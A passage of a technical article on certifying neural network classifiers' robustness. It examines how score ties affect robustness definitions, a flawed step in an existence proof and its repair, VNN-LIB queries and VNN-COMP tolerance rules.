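The open ball of radius 0.4 around the origin excludes its boundary, so it contains no tie, and the toy classifier is robust on it under every convention. Any larger ball around the origin, open or closed, contains points where C scores above 2, so the classifier is not robust on it under any convention. For this classifier, the choice of convention matters only for the closed ball of radius 0.4.

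Similarly, for any classifier with continuous scores, if the strict radius r is finite, the strict requirement holds on every closed ball of radius less than r but fails on the closed ball of radius r. If every margin were positive on that ball, the smallest margin would be positive, and by continuity the margins would stay positive slightly beyond it, so the strict radius would be larger than r.

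The weak requirement holds at its own radius. Every boundary point is a limit of points closer to the centre, where the margins are at least zero, and a limit of nonnegative values cannot be negative.

This is why defining the radius as a least upper bound is safer than defining it as the largest robust ε. Wu and colleagues describe verification as computing the largest ε for which the network is robust on a closed ball. Under their strict requirement, the toy classifier has no such value, because it is robust at every ε below 0.4 but not at 0.4. Detavernier and De Bock instead look for the smallest ε at which robustness fails. That value exists when the requirement is strict and the neighbourhoods are closed.

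The boundary also explains why sufficient conditions for robustness tend to use ">". For affine scores, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that the label is fixed on the closed ball if each margin at the centre is greater than ε times the dual norm of the weight difference. At ε = 0.4, the toy classifier's margin over C is 2 and the threshold is also 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the theorem does not apply. The classifier would meet the condition if it used "≥", but the label would then be guaranteed the strictly highest score only on the open ball.

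*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) also treats a tie as not certified, using an extra network output that stands for "not certified". To compute this output, the method adds ε times the sum of the rival's and the predicted class's Lipschitz constants to each rival's score, then takes the highest result. It certifies the prediction only if the predicted class's score is greater than this value. For the toy classifier at ε = 0.4, the extra output is 0 + (5 + 0) × 0.4 = 2, which equals A's score, so the method does not certify the prediction. At ε = 0.39, the extra output is 1.95, so the method certifies it.

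*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires the infimum (greatest lower bound) of each margin over the ball to be above zero. On a closed ball with continuous scores, the margin reaches its infimum, so this is equivalent to the strict requirement that the margin be positive at every point. On an open ball, the infimum condition is stronger. For example, the toy classifier's margin over C is positive at every point of the open ball of radius 0.4, but its infimum there is zero.

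### Ties that cover a whole region

The conventions can disagree about much more than one value of ε. Take a network with a single input x and two classes, with scores

f₁(x) = 0,  f₂(x) = −max(0, 1 − x).

This network needs only one ReLU unit. At x = 0 the scores are 0 and −1, so it predicts class 1. As x increases, class 1's lead shrinks until the two classes tie at x = 1. They stay tied for every larger x, so class 2 never overtakes class 1.

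The strict radius at x = 0 is therefore 1, while the weak radius is infinite. Under the lowest-index rule, the radius is infinite if class 1 is listed first, and it is 1 if class 2 is listed first. Switching to open balls does not help, because the open ball at ε = 2 contains an interval of tied inputs.

For smooth networks, the regularity condition of Lezeau and Lotz rules out such ties, so the strict and weak radii are equal. They are also equal for affine scores if no two classes have the same weights.

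ReLU networks have no such guarantee. For example, the networks in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* have no bias terms, so any input that turns off every ReLU unit in the last hidden layer gives all classes a score of 0. Such inputs can fill a region of the input space.

With wide enough ties, a classifier can use two different labels and still meet the weak requirement around every input. Wurm describes an example in which class 1's score rises from 0 to 1/2, stays at 1/2 for x between −1/2 and 1/2, and then rises to 1. Class 2's score is 1 minus class 1's. (One piece of the printed formula is x − 1 where it should be x, since otherwise the score jumps.)

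Wurm states that this classifier is robust everywhere at ε = 1, but the largest ε that works is 1/2. Around x = 0, a ball of radius 1/2 contains only ties, while any larger ball contains points where class 1 leads and points where class 2 leads. The tied strip must be at least 2ε wide, not ε as Wurm states.

The example also shows that two weak certificates can contradict each other. The weak requirement holds for class 1 at x = 1 and for class 2 at x = −1, both with ε = 1. Both balls contain x = 0, so the certificates assign it two different labels. This cannot happen under the strict requirement or the lowest-index rule, because each input in a certified ball then has exactly one label.

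### Which convention to use

The strict requirement is usually the best choice for a certificate. It implies all the others, so the certificate stays valid if someone reorders the classes or runs the network in software with a different tie rule. Many tools already prove the strict requirement, because they compute a lower bound on each margin and accept the input only if every bound is above zero, as *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) does. Few inputs are likely to fail only because a bound is exactly zero.

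The main objection to the strict requirement is that it can count harmless ties as failures. With class 1 first in the list, a program running the one-unit network above would return class 1 for every input, yet no strict certificate at x = 0 can reach ε = 1. If ties like this matter in a particular system, it makes sense to use the tie rule of the program that will run. The robustness claim must then include both the rule and the class order, and it no longer applies if either changes.

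A counterexample should be an input where a rival class scores strictly higher than the predicted class. Such an input violates the weak requirement and therefore every other convention. A tie refutes only the stricter claims, so a program with a fixed tie rule does not necessarily misclassify the tied inputs that Charon returns. The toy classifier at ε = 0.4 has neither a strict certificate nor a counterexample valid under every convention, so it is most informative to report the tie.

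The weak requirement is convenient in theory because it does not depend on the class order, its radius is itself a robust value of ε, and constructions such as Wurm's rely on it. But it is a poor basis for test results. A network that gives every class a score of 0 on every input meets the weak requirement for any label at any ε. If the label is the true class, every test input counts as correct and certified, even though the network's scores are the same for all of them. Under the lowest-index rule, only the inputs in the first class would count, and under the strict requirement, none would.

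Comparing whole argmax sets makes sense when the software returns all the tied classes instead of picking one. It can also be useful when two outputs are exact copies. They tie wherever either has the top score, so the strict requirement fails at every such input, however stable the prediction is. Under set comparison, the prediction stays the same as long as no other class ties with or overtakes the pair. If one class has the unique top score at the centre, set comparison gives the same result as the strict requirement.

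## What the assumption of no ties permits and what it assumes away

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a tie rule by assuming that there are no ties, but they don't say which inputs this assumption covers.

The assumption of no ties could cover only the inputs in M, the set on which the classifier is supposed to be robust. Each of these inputs would then have a definite label, but ties could still occur elsewhere in the ball around it. The assumption could also cover every point in those balls, or the whole domain. The whole domain is probably the most natural reading, because the assumption comes right after the explanation of how f classifies an input.

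The road-sign classifier satisfies the assumption under some of these readings but not others. It has no tie at the input (1, 1), and none in the ℓ∞ ball around it if ε is below 0.75, but the tie at (0.25, 0.25) makes the assumption false for the plane as a whole.

### Without ties, the label cannot change

For continuous scores and any number of classes, assuming that a ball contains no ties is the same as assuming that the classifier is robust on it.

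Let S be a connected set of inputs, meaning that S cannot be divided into two non-empty, non-overlapping parts that are both open within S. A part is open within S if, for each of its points, all sufficiently close points of S also belong to it. Every ε-ball in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ is connected because the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The same is true of a ball clipped to the valid pixel range.

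For each class i, let Uᵢ be the set of points in S where i scores strictly higher than every other class. These sets have three properties:

- Each Uᵢ is open within S. If i leads every rival at some point, continuity keeps all of those leads positive at nearby points.
- No two of them overlap, because two classes cannot each score higher than the other.
- If S contains no ties, together they cover S, because every point has a single top class.

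If two of these sets were non-empty, one of them and the union of the others would divide S into two non-empty open parts, which is impossible because S is connected. So only one Uᵢ is non-empty, and class i has the strictly highest score at every point of S.

When S is the ε-ball around x, the winning class must be the one predicted at x, so the classifier meets the strict requirement. The strict requirement also rules out ties by definition, so strict robustness is equivalent to having no ties in the ball. A robustness proof that assumes there are no ties in the ball is therefore circular. However, a program can use the equivalence to prove strict robustness by showing that the ball contains no ties, without searching separately for label changes.

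The argument needs continuous scores and a connected set of inputs. Suppose class 1 scores 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, and class 2 does the reverse. Both labels occur without a tie because the scores jump at zero. Labels can also change without a tie on a finite grid of stored images, because the tie can fall between two grid points. Computers work with finite sets of numbers too, so the argument applies to the real-valued network rather than to the program that runs it.

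Now let S be the whole domain. If the domain is connected, as the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is, a continuous classifier with no ties anywhere gives the same answer for every input. Any classifier that uses at least two labels must have ties, because every path from one label to another passes through one. With two or more input coordinates there are infinitely many ties, since infinitely many separate paths connect two images with different labels. (It also follows that no such classifier can be robust at every input, whatever the value of ε.)

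### Does it help that ties are rare?

Ties are rare when the scores are affine and no two classes have the same score function. If two scores have different weights, they are equal only on a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), which has zero volume. If the weights are the same but the constants differ, the scores are never equal. The set of all ties therefore has zero volume, and an input drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being a tie.

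This supports assuming that there is no tie at the input, but not that there are none in the ball. For the road-sign classifier at ε = 0.9, the ties in the ℓ∞ ball form a line segment from (0.1, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.1). The segment has zero area, but it separates the rest of the ball from a triangle, about 1.4% of the ball's area, where the label is "speed limit".

Even for single inputs, the probability of a tie depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and uses their values as the scores of its two classes. Ties occur where the pixels are equal, on a diagonal line with zero area. But if each pixel independently takes one of 256 stored values with equal probability, the two are equal in 256 of the 65,536 possible images, or about 0.4%. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are often similar, so ties would presumably be more common there.

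ReLU networks, as the one-unit example showed, can also have ties with positive volume. In another example, the input is a single number x and the scores are

f₁(x) = max(0, x),  f₂(x) = max(0, 2x).

Both scores are 0 for every x ≤ 0, so the classes tie there, and class 2 has the higher score for every x > 0. Under the lowest-index rule, the classifier predicts class 1 when x ≤ 0 and class 2 when x > 0. If ties go to the later class instead, it predicts class 2 for every x, so its prediction never changes.

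Adding a nonzero constant b to f₁ removes the tied region. If b is positive, class 1 has the higher score for all negative x, and the only tie is at x = b. If b is negative, class 2 always has the higher score. More generally, a ReLU network has finitely many affine pieces, so the difference between two scores is constant on only finitely many of them. Two classes can tie throughout a region only if the constants added to their scores exactly cancel one of those differences. Constants drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid such a cancellation with probability one.

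So tied regions are unusual in networks that add a separate constant to each score. But removing the tied region does not necessarily make the prediction more meaningful. With b = 10⁻⁹, class 1 wins at every negative input by a billionth, and the sign of b determines the prediction there, as the tie rule did before.

### The two-class existence theorem

Wang and colleagues assume there are no ties in order to prove that provably robust networks exist. Their existence was in question because training for provable robustness greatly reduces accuracy. In 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* reported that the best provably robust networks had below 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with over 99% for ordinary ones. An existence theorem can show that this gap does not come from a basic limit on what provably robust networks can represent.

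Under the classical universal approximation theorem, neural networks can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain. That isn't enough here, because an accurate network can still have loose interval bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), which proved the first existence result of this kind, for ReLU networks, gives an example in which outputs must be certified to stay between 0 and 1, with an allowed error of 1/4. One network has interval bounds of 0 and 1.5 and fails, while another has bounds of 0 and 1 and passes. The classical theorem would be enough if the verifier could compute exact output ranges, but exact verifiers don't scale well.

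Wang and colleagues extend the result to "squashable" activation functions. A function is squashable if it is nondecreasing with different finite limits at −∞ and +∞, as the sigmoid is, or if such a function can be built from it. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. For any continuous function f on a compact (closed and bounded) domain and any δ > 0, they construct a network whose interval bounds on every box in the domain extend at most δ beyond the true range of f on that box. They call this δ-interval approximation.

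Theorem 7.4 applies it to a classifier f with one output and a threshold of 0.5. The theorem assumes that f is ε-robust on M and that f(z) ≠ 0.5 at every point z of every ball. Under these assumptions, there is a network that agrees with f on M and whose interval bounds on each ball lie entirely on one side of the threshold.

In the proof, δ′ is the smallest distance between f and 0.5 over all the balls, and the network δ-interval approximates f for some δ < δ′. If f is below 0.5 on a ball, its highest value there is at most 0.5 − δ′. The network's upper bound is at most δ higher, so it is still below 0.5. The argument for the other class is the same with the signs reversed.

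Excluding the value 0.5 makes δ′ positive. If f equals 0.5 everywhere, it is robust because 0.5 belongs to the upper class, but an approximation that outputs 0.5 − δ would put every input in the lower class.

Excluding ties is a stronger assumption than a footnote in the paper suggests when it describes this as eliminating a "corner case". Each ball is connected and f is continuous, so if f never equals 0.5 on a ball, it stays on one side of 0.5 there. The exclusion therefore implies that f is ε-robust on M, and the theorem could drop robustness from its assumptions. Robustness does not imply the exclusion, because a robust f may equal 0.5 at points in a ball that belongs to the upper class.

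The exclusion is unnecessary when M is finite. On the lower-class balls, the maximum of f is 0.5 − γ for some γ > 0. (If there are no such balls, any positive γ works.) The shifted function f + γ/2 is at least γ/2 above the threshold on the upper-class balls and at least γ/2 below it on the lower-class balls. The original proof then works for this function with any δ < γ/2.

The proof needs the union of the balls to be compact, though the theorem allows any M within the domain. Suppose f(x) = x on [−1, 1], ε = 0.1 and M = [0, 0.4). The balls then cover [−0.1, 0.5), where f never equals 0.5 but comes arbitrarily close to it, so the distance from f(x) to 0.5 has no positive minimum. Any compact M, such as a finite one, avoids this problem.

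A positive gap matters beyond this proof. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) considers the inputs −2, 0 and 2, where the sign of the output gives the class, 0 belongs to the positive class, and the other two belong to the negative class. The inputs are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive exactly between −1 and 1. But the paper proves that no ReLU network has interval bounds that certify all three inputs at every radius below 1.

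Any single radius below 1 is possible. At 0.9, the network

N(x) = 0.05 − ReLU(x − 0.9) − ReLU(−x − 0.9)

has interval bounds of exactly 0.05 on the middle ball and at most −0.15 on the other two. It stops certifying the middle input at a radius of 0.925, because interval arithmetic then subtracts both ReLU terms at their maximum, although no single x makes both of them positive. A larger radius needs a different network. As the radius approaches 1, the balls with different labels get arbitrarily close to each other, and no positive gap works for all of them.

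### Where the many-class proof breaks down

Theorem A.6 is the version for a classifier with one score per class. If f is continuous and ε-robust on M, then some network agrees with f on M and is provably robust there. Provable robustness here means that every combination of scores within the interval bounds gives the same class.

The scores need some preparation first, because the ranges of two scores can overlap even when one class wins throughout the ball, as with the road-sign classifier at radius 0.5. Approximating the original scores more closely would not remove this overlap.

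The proof therefore replaces f with a new function f̂, which keeps the absolute value of the winning score and sets all the others to zero. It then states, "if f is continuous, then f̂ is continuous", and applies the interval approximation theorem to f̂. But f̂ generally jumps wherever the label changes. Take two classes with scores x and 1 − x on the domain from 0 to 1. Then

f̂(x) = (0, 1 − x) for x < 0.5,  f̂(x) = (x, 0) for x > 0.5.

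The value is close to (0, 0.5) just below 0.5 and close to (0.5, 0) just above it. The interval approximation theorem does not apply because it is for continuous functions, and this function is discontinuous at 0.5.

A slightly different choice of δ does not fix the proof in this example either. The smallest nonzero entry of f̂ is 0.5, and the proof requires an error below half of that, 0.25. The first entry jumps from 0 to 0.5, so any continuous function is off by at least 0.25 on one side of the jump. ReLU and sigmoid networks are continuous, so none of them can be accurate enough.

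If the winning score is zero where the label changes, f̂ can be continuous, but the proof's next step, which takes the smallest nonzero entry of f̂ over the whole domain, then fails. For example, with scores x and −x on the domain from −1 to 1, the winning score is |x| and f̂ has no jump at 0, but f̂ has no smallest nonzero entry because |x| takes arbitrarily small positive values.

These two failures cover every useful case on a connected domain. Suppose f̂ is continuous and has a smallest nonzero entry δ′. At each point, every coordinate of f̂ is then either zero or at least δ′. A continuous function on a connected domain that took both kinds of value would also take the values in between, so each coordinate is either zero everywhere or positive everywhere. At least one is positive, and no two can be positive at the same point, so f always predicts the same class.

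The assumption of no ties rescues the proof only by making the theorem trivial. If it covers the whole of a connected domain, then f has only one label, by the connectedness argument, and f̂ is continuous. But a network that always outputs 1 for that class and 0 for the others then satisfies the theorem. If the assumption covers only the balls, the theorem is not trivial, but f̂ can still jump between them. In the example with scores x and 1 − x, the balls of radius 0.1 around 0.1 and 0.9 contain no ties, and f̂ jumps at 0.5, which is outside both.

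A disconnected domain is the exception. If the domain consists only of the numbers from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1, the same classifier has two labels and no ties, f̂ is continuous, and the proof works. The paper allows this case because it requires the domain to be compact but does not require it to be connected. Such a domain is odd for images, however, because it excludes most of the inputs between any two test images.

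This proof is from the 2021 text of the paper, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages*. The published abstract includes the same approximation theorem and result about computational difficulty, but not ties or the many-class extension, so the 2021 text is the one to cite for the gap. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Programming Language Principles for AI Systems* (2025), again defines robustness by equal argmaxes. Its chapter introducing the approximation theorem contains a sentence saying that provably robust networks can always be constructed, but no separate theorem for many classes.

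### A repaired proof

The repair is to use the winner's lead instead of its score. For each class i, let

hᵢ(z) = max(0, fᵢ(z) − max fⱼ(z)), with the inner maximum taken over all rivals j.

If class i alone has the highest score at z, hᵢ(z) is its smallest pairwise margin and every other entry of h is zero. If classes tie for the highest score, all entries are zero. Differences and maxima of continuous functions are continuous, so h is continuous everywhere, including where the label changes and one class's entry falls to zero before another's starts to rise.

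Assume that M is compact (for example, finite), that all the balls lie in the domain of f, and that f has a unique winner at every point of every ball. As shown above, the last assumption is equivalent to the strict requirement around every input in M. The union Z of the balls is compact, and the winner's lead is continuous and positive on Z, so the lead has a smallest value δ′ > 0 there.

Suppose a network δ-interval approximates every entry of h, for some δ < δ′/2. Throughout the ball around x, a single entry hᵢ is at least δ′ and all the others are zero. The network's lower bound for class i on the ball is therefore at least δ′ − δ > δ′/2, and its upper bounds for the other classes are at most δ < δ′/2. Class i has the highest score in every combination of scores within these bounds, so the network is provably robust at x. Because x is in the ball, the network also predicts i at x, so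 it agrees with f on M.

With scores x and 1 − x, M = {0.1, 0.9} and ε = 0.1, the balls run from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1. The entries of h are

h₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1),  h₂(x) = max(0, 1 − 2x).

On the left ball, class 2's lead falls from 1 to 0.6, and on the right ball, class 1's lead rises from 0.6 to 1. So δ′ = 0.6, and any δ below 0.3 works. With δ = 0.25, the network's bounds on the left ball lie between 0.35 and 1.25 for class 2 and between −0.25 and 0.25 for class 1. Both entries of h are zero at x = 0.5, where f has a tie, but this causes no problem because 0.5 is in neither ball.

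The original scores in this small example have separate ranges on each ball, but those of the road-sign classifier overlap at radius 0.5. The lead of "stop" over its best rival there is exactly x₂, which runs from 0.5 to 1.5, while the entries for "yield" and "speed limit" are zero. These ranges do not overlap, so any δ below 0.25 gives a network whose interval bounds prove that the label stays fixed.

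A different target function removes the need for a unique winner, at least when M is finite. Suppose that a tie rule gives every input one label and that this label stays fixed on each ball. Let Kᵢ be the union of the balls with label i. These sets cannot overlap, since a shared point would have two labels, so there is a smallest distance D > 0 between any two of them. Use the targets

gᵢ(z) = max(0, 1 − dist(z, Kᵢ)/D).

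Each gᵢ is continuous, equal to 1 on Kᵢ and equal to 0 on every ball with a different label. The winner's lead on the balls is therefore 1, and any δ < 1/2 is small enough. (If all the balls have the same label, any positive D will do.)

This construction covers the classifier with scores max(0, x) and max(0, 2x) under the lowest-index rule. With ε = 0.5, the label is class 1 throughout the ball around −1, where the scores tie, and class 2 throughout the ball around 1. The balls are a distance of 1 apart, so the targets exist, and the resulting network has a strict winner in the first ball, where the original classifier had only a tie. The existence theorem therefore requires a definite label for each ball, but not the absence of ties. The construction doesn't use the scores of f, so f doesn't have to be continuous.

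*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* also replaces the assumption of no ties with an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Its classifiers take floating-point inputs between −1 and 1, of which there are finitely many. A network can therefore match a target exactly at every input, and its interval bounds on every box can equal the target's true minimum and maximum there, even if the target jumps between values. A target that is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others is then enough to turn any robust classifier of this kind into a provably robust network with the same predictions on M.

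None of these existence proofs gives a practical way to build a classifier. The construction by Wang and colleagues covers the domain with a grid so fine that the target changes by less than δ/3 between neighbouring grid points. In the example with δ = 0.25, h₁ and h₂ change at a rate of up to 2, so the spacing must be below 1/24 and the grid needs at least 25 cells. At the same spacing, a grid for CIFAR-10 images would need at least 25^3,072 cells. A smaller δ′ requires an even finer grid.

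A more efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Wang and colleagues show that even estimating the lowest and highest output of a given network is NP-hard when inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the allowed error is any fixed number below 1/2. (An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve by estimating 1/2 for both.) A fast network with accurate interval bounds would provide such estimates quickly, so finding one must also be hard, even when starting from a network that is already robust.

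## Writing the property so that a program can prove it

A program that checks one given network usually searches for a counterexample, a point in the ball where some other class scores at least as high as the predicted class. Because robustness is a claim about every point in the ball, a single counterexample refutes it, and proving that none exists certifies it.

### The negated property

Let i be the class that the network predicts at the centre of the ball, which the program can find by running the network once. Negating the strict requirement gives a search for a point z in the ball with

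fⱼ(z) ≥ fᵢ(z) for at least one rival j.

Negating the weak requirement gives the same search with ">" in place of "≥". Under the lowest-index rule, the search uses "≥" if the rival class j comes before i in the list of classes, because j then wins a tie, and ">" if j comes after i.

Suppose there are ten classes and the network predicts class 4. Strict robustness requires nine margins to be positive, joined by "and", so its negation has nine alternatives joined by "or":

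f₁ ≥ f₄, or f₂ ≥ f₄, or f₃ ≥ f₄, or f₅ ≥ f₄, and so on up to f₁₀ ≥ f₄.

Under the weak requirement, all nine alternatives use ">". Under the lowest-index rule, the alternatives for classes 1 to 3 keep "≥" and the other six use ">".

Joining the alternatives with "and" by mistake can produce a false certificate. Take the classifier with classes A, B and C and the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. C scores higher than A in part of this ball, but B never does. At no point do B and C both score at least as high as A, so a program that searched for such a point would find none and certify a classifier that is not robust.

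A program can minimise the margin for each alternative separately over the ball, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues do. On a closed ball with continuous scores, the strict requirement fails exactly when at least one of these minima is zero or less, and the weak requirement fails exactly when at least one is below zero. The same computation therefore checks both requirements, which give different results only when the smallest minimum is exactly zero.

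### The query in VNN-LIB

Many verification tools read queries written in a common language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the language's original version and its successor. A query lists conditions on a network's inputs and outputs that together describe a counterexample. The network itself is in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks. A tool returns "sat" (satisfiable) and an input if it finds one that meets all the conditions, or "unsat" if it proves that none exists.

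The VNN-LIB 1.0 conditions below are for the road-sign classifier and the closed ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.75 around (1, 1). X0 and X1 are the inputs, and Y0, Y1 and Y2 are the scores for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit".

```
(assert (>= X0 0.25))
(assert (<= X0 1.75))
(assert (>= X1 0.25))
(assert (<= X1 1.75))
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2)))
```

The operator comes before the two things it compares, so `(<= Y0 Y1)` means Y0 ≤ Y1. The first four lines describe the ball, and the last is the negated strict requirement. Only the input (0.25, 0.25), where "stop" and "speed limit" tie, meets all five conditions. The correct answer is therefore "sat", and the tie is the counterexample. Using `<` instead of `<=` in the last line would test the weak requirement, and the correct answer would be "unsat".

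The example query that Roy and colleagues give for version 1.0 also ends with `(<= Y0 Y1)`, so it treats a tie as a counterexample. Readers can check a published certificate's tie convention by looking at this inequality sign in the query file. If the file differs from the prose definition in the paper, the file is more reliable.

Version 1.0 had no formal description of its syntax, and tools came to accept incompatible variants of it. It also did not specify what kind of numbers the variables stood for, so users could not state in a query whether they meant real or floating-point arithmetic.

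### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025) announced the new standard on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. A query now starts with its version number and a declaration of each network, which gives the shape and number type of every input and output. For the road-sign classifier, the declaration and the output condition are:

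```
(declare-network signs
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

The grammar includes both `<` and `<=`, so a user can write the strict, weak and lowest-index versions in a standard way. Some tools may not support both operators, however. The parser in Agate, an early-stage tool that took part in a 2026 competition, did not yet support strict inequalities, so it could not read a query for the weak requirement written with `<`.

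Whether two classes tie can depend on the number type. Suppose two classes have the constant scores 1 + 10⁻⁹ and 1. Over the real numbers, the first class always leads. In 32-bit floating point, both scores round to 1, so the classes tie at every input and a query with `<=` is satisfiable. In version 2.0, the declared type determines the meaning of each comparison. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, with no automatic conversion between, say, 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

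A user who declares the type `real` lets the tool treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the program that runs. Roy and colleagues allowed this because declaring every real-valued tool non-compliant would have excluded many existing tools.

Version 2.0 also precisely defines a query as the question of whether, given the networks, some assignment of values to the inputs makes all the assertions true. This is hard to define because ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any network format must supply, such as its number types, the function each stored model computes and the meaning of "≤". A new ONNX release then requires a new network theory but no change to VNN-LIB. They wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language that also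 checks proofs, to rule out internal inconsistencies.

The new grammar allows variables to be multiplied together, so a single line can describe an ℓ2 ball. For the toy classifier with classes A, B and C, the ball of radius 0.4 around the origin is

```
(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 0.16))
```

With real numbers and `<=` in the output condition, this query has one solution, the tie at (0.24, 0.32). A tool doesn't have to support products, but the standard includes a command-line interface through which the tool can report what it supports. Label invariance around one input doesn't require the other additions, such as queries about several networks at once or about hidden layers.

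### Equality and tolerance in the verification competition

Research groups compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and four of the six in the other track came only in version 2.0. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout and −150 for an incorrect answer. If tools disagree, the one that answered "sat" must supply a valid counterexample.

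The rules describe a robustness query as a list of alternatives in which "any of the other classes is predicted". This wording does not specify how to treat a tie, so that depends on the inequalities in each query file. The treatment of ties matters a great deal in some benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of three networks that recognise 43 kinds of German road sign and have mostly binary weights. One of the networks has only binary parameters. If its activations are also ±1, its scores are whole numbers, and ties are presumably much more common than in an ordinary network.

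Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has counterexamples only because its property allows equality. It encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks with two outputs, y₁ and y₂. A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and y₂ is positive unless every coordinate of the input is exactly 0 or 1. Since the network is continuous, y₂ cannot be negative at those points either, so every counterexample has y₂ = 0. Replacing "≤" with "<" would make all 50 satisfiable queries unsatisfiable.

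Rounding makes such borderline cases hard to judge. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the conditions by up to 10⁻⁶. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that the choice only swapped fifth and sixth place.

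The effect on individual answers was larger. In the main track, the small tolerance raised the number of incorrect results (or missing counterexamples) from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. The number for SobolBox, which can answer "unsat" from sampling, without a proof, rose from 55 to 437. Each tool's number of accepted "unsat" answers fell by as much as its count of incorrect results rose, and its number of accepted "sat" answers did not change. The tolerance therefore turned 433 "unsat" answers from correct to incorrect, 51 of them from tools other than SobolBox.

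Some of these answers may have been right about the original query. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a tolerance on the conditions changes the problem, because a query with no solution can gain one once its conditions are looser. The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input, which must lie exactly in the specified ball. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment and check the outputs. If the outputs also meet the conditions exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and can refute another tool's "unsat". If they miss by at most 10⁻⁴, the organisers put it in a separate category, "correct with tolerance", and do not use it to penalise other tools. (The report states both that only exact counterexamples earn the regular score and that those in the separate category receive full points.)

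For the road-sign classifier at ε = 0.74999, the lowest score for "stop" in the ℓ∞ ball is 0.50002, at the corner (0.25001, 0.25001). "Stop" still leads "speed limit" by 0.00002 there, so the classifier is robust and "unsat" is correct. But a tool that returned this corner as a counterexample would miss the condition by less than 10⁻⁴ and avoid a penalty. Two tools could therefore give contradictory answers without either being penalized.

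A tolerance of this size also blurs the difference between the strict and weak requirements. At ε = 0.75, the tie at (0.25, 0.25) is an exact counterexample if the query uses `<=`. If the query uses `<`, the tie just misses the condition and counts as a counterexample only within the tolerance. The two queries remain distinct only because the rules do not let such a case refute an "unsat" result.

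The tolerance is absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score of the classifier with classes A, B and C by 20,000 changes no prediction but reduces A's lead over B at the origin from 1 to 0.00005. The origin then falls within the tolerance, although A still clearly has the highest score there. A tolerance relative to the typical size of the scores would avoid this, but the organisers would have to define that size for each network.

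### Bounding differences instead of scores

Proving "unsat" usually relies on bounds, and the way a tool computes them can decide whether the proof succeeds. Add 5x₁ to every score of the classifier with classes A, B and C:

f_A(x) = 2 + 5x₁,  f_B(x) = 1 + 5.3x₁ − 0.4x₂,  f_C(x) = 8x₁ + 4x₂.

All scores change by the same amount at each input, so the predictions and the robustness radius stay the same. With ε = 0.2 under ℓ∞, each coordinate runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 1 for A and upper bounds of 2.14 for B and 2.4 for C. A's lower bound is below both upper bounds, so the proof fails.

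The differences are

f_A − f_B = 1 − 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂,  f_A − f_C = 2 − 3x₁ − 4x₂.

The shared term 5x₁ cancels. The first difference is at least 1 − 0.06 − 0.08 = 0.86 and the second is at least 2 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.6, so A has the highest score throughout the ball.

As with the road-sign scores, separate bounds ignore that the classes' scores depend on the same input. A's lower bound uses x₁ = −0.2, while C's upper bound uses x₁ = 0.2. Subtracting C's upper bound from A's lower bound gives 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, which is 2 below the true minimum of 0.6. This error equals the width of the shared term's range, from −1 to 1.

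For affine scores under ℓ∞, the best lower bounds on the margin that the two methods can give are

separate: mⱼ(x) − ε(‖wᵢ‖₁ + ‖wⱼ‖₁),

difference: mⱼ(x) − ε‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁.

By the triangle inequality, the second is never lower than the first. They are equal only if no input coordinate moves both scores in the same direction. In the altered example, separate bounds prove robustness only up to 1/10.7 ≈ 0.093, about a third of the true ℓ∞ radius of 2/7. B sets this limit, although C is the nearer rival. Replacing the shared term 5x₁ with 50x₁ would lower the limit to about 0.01 without changing any prediction.

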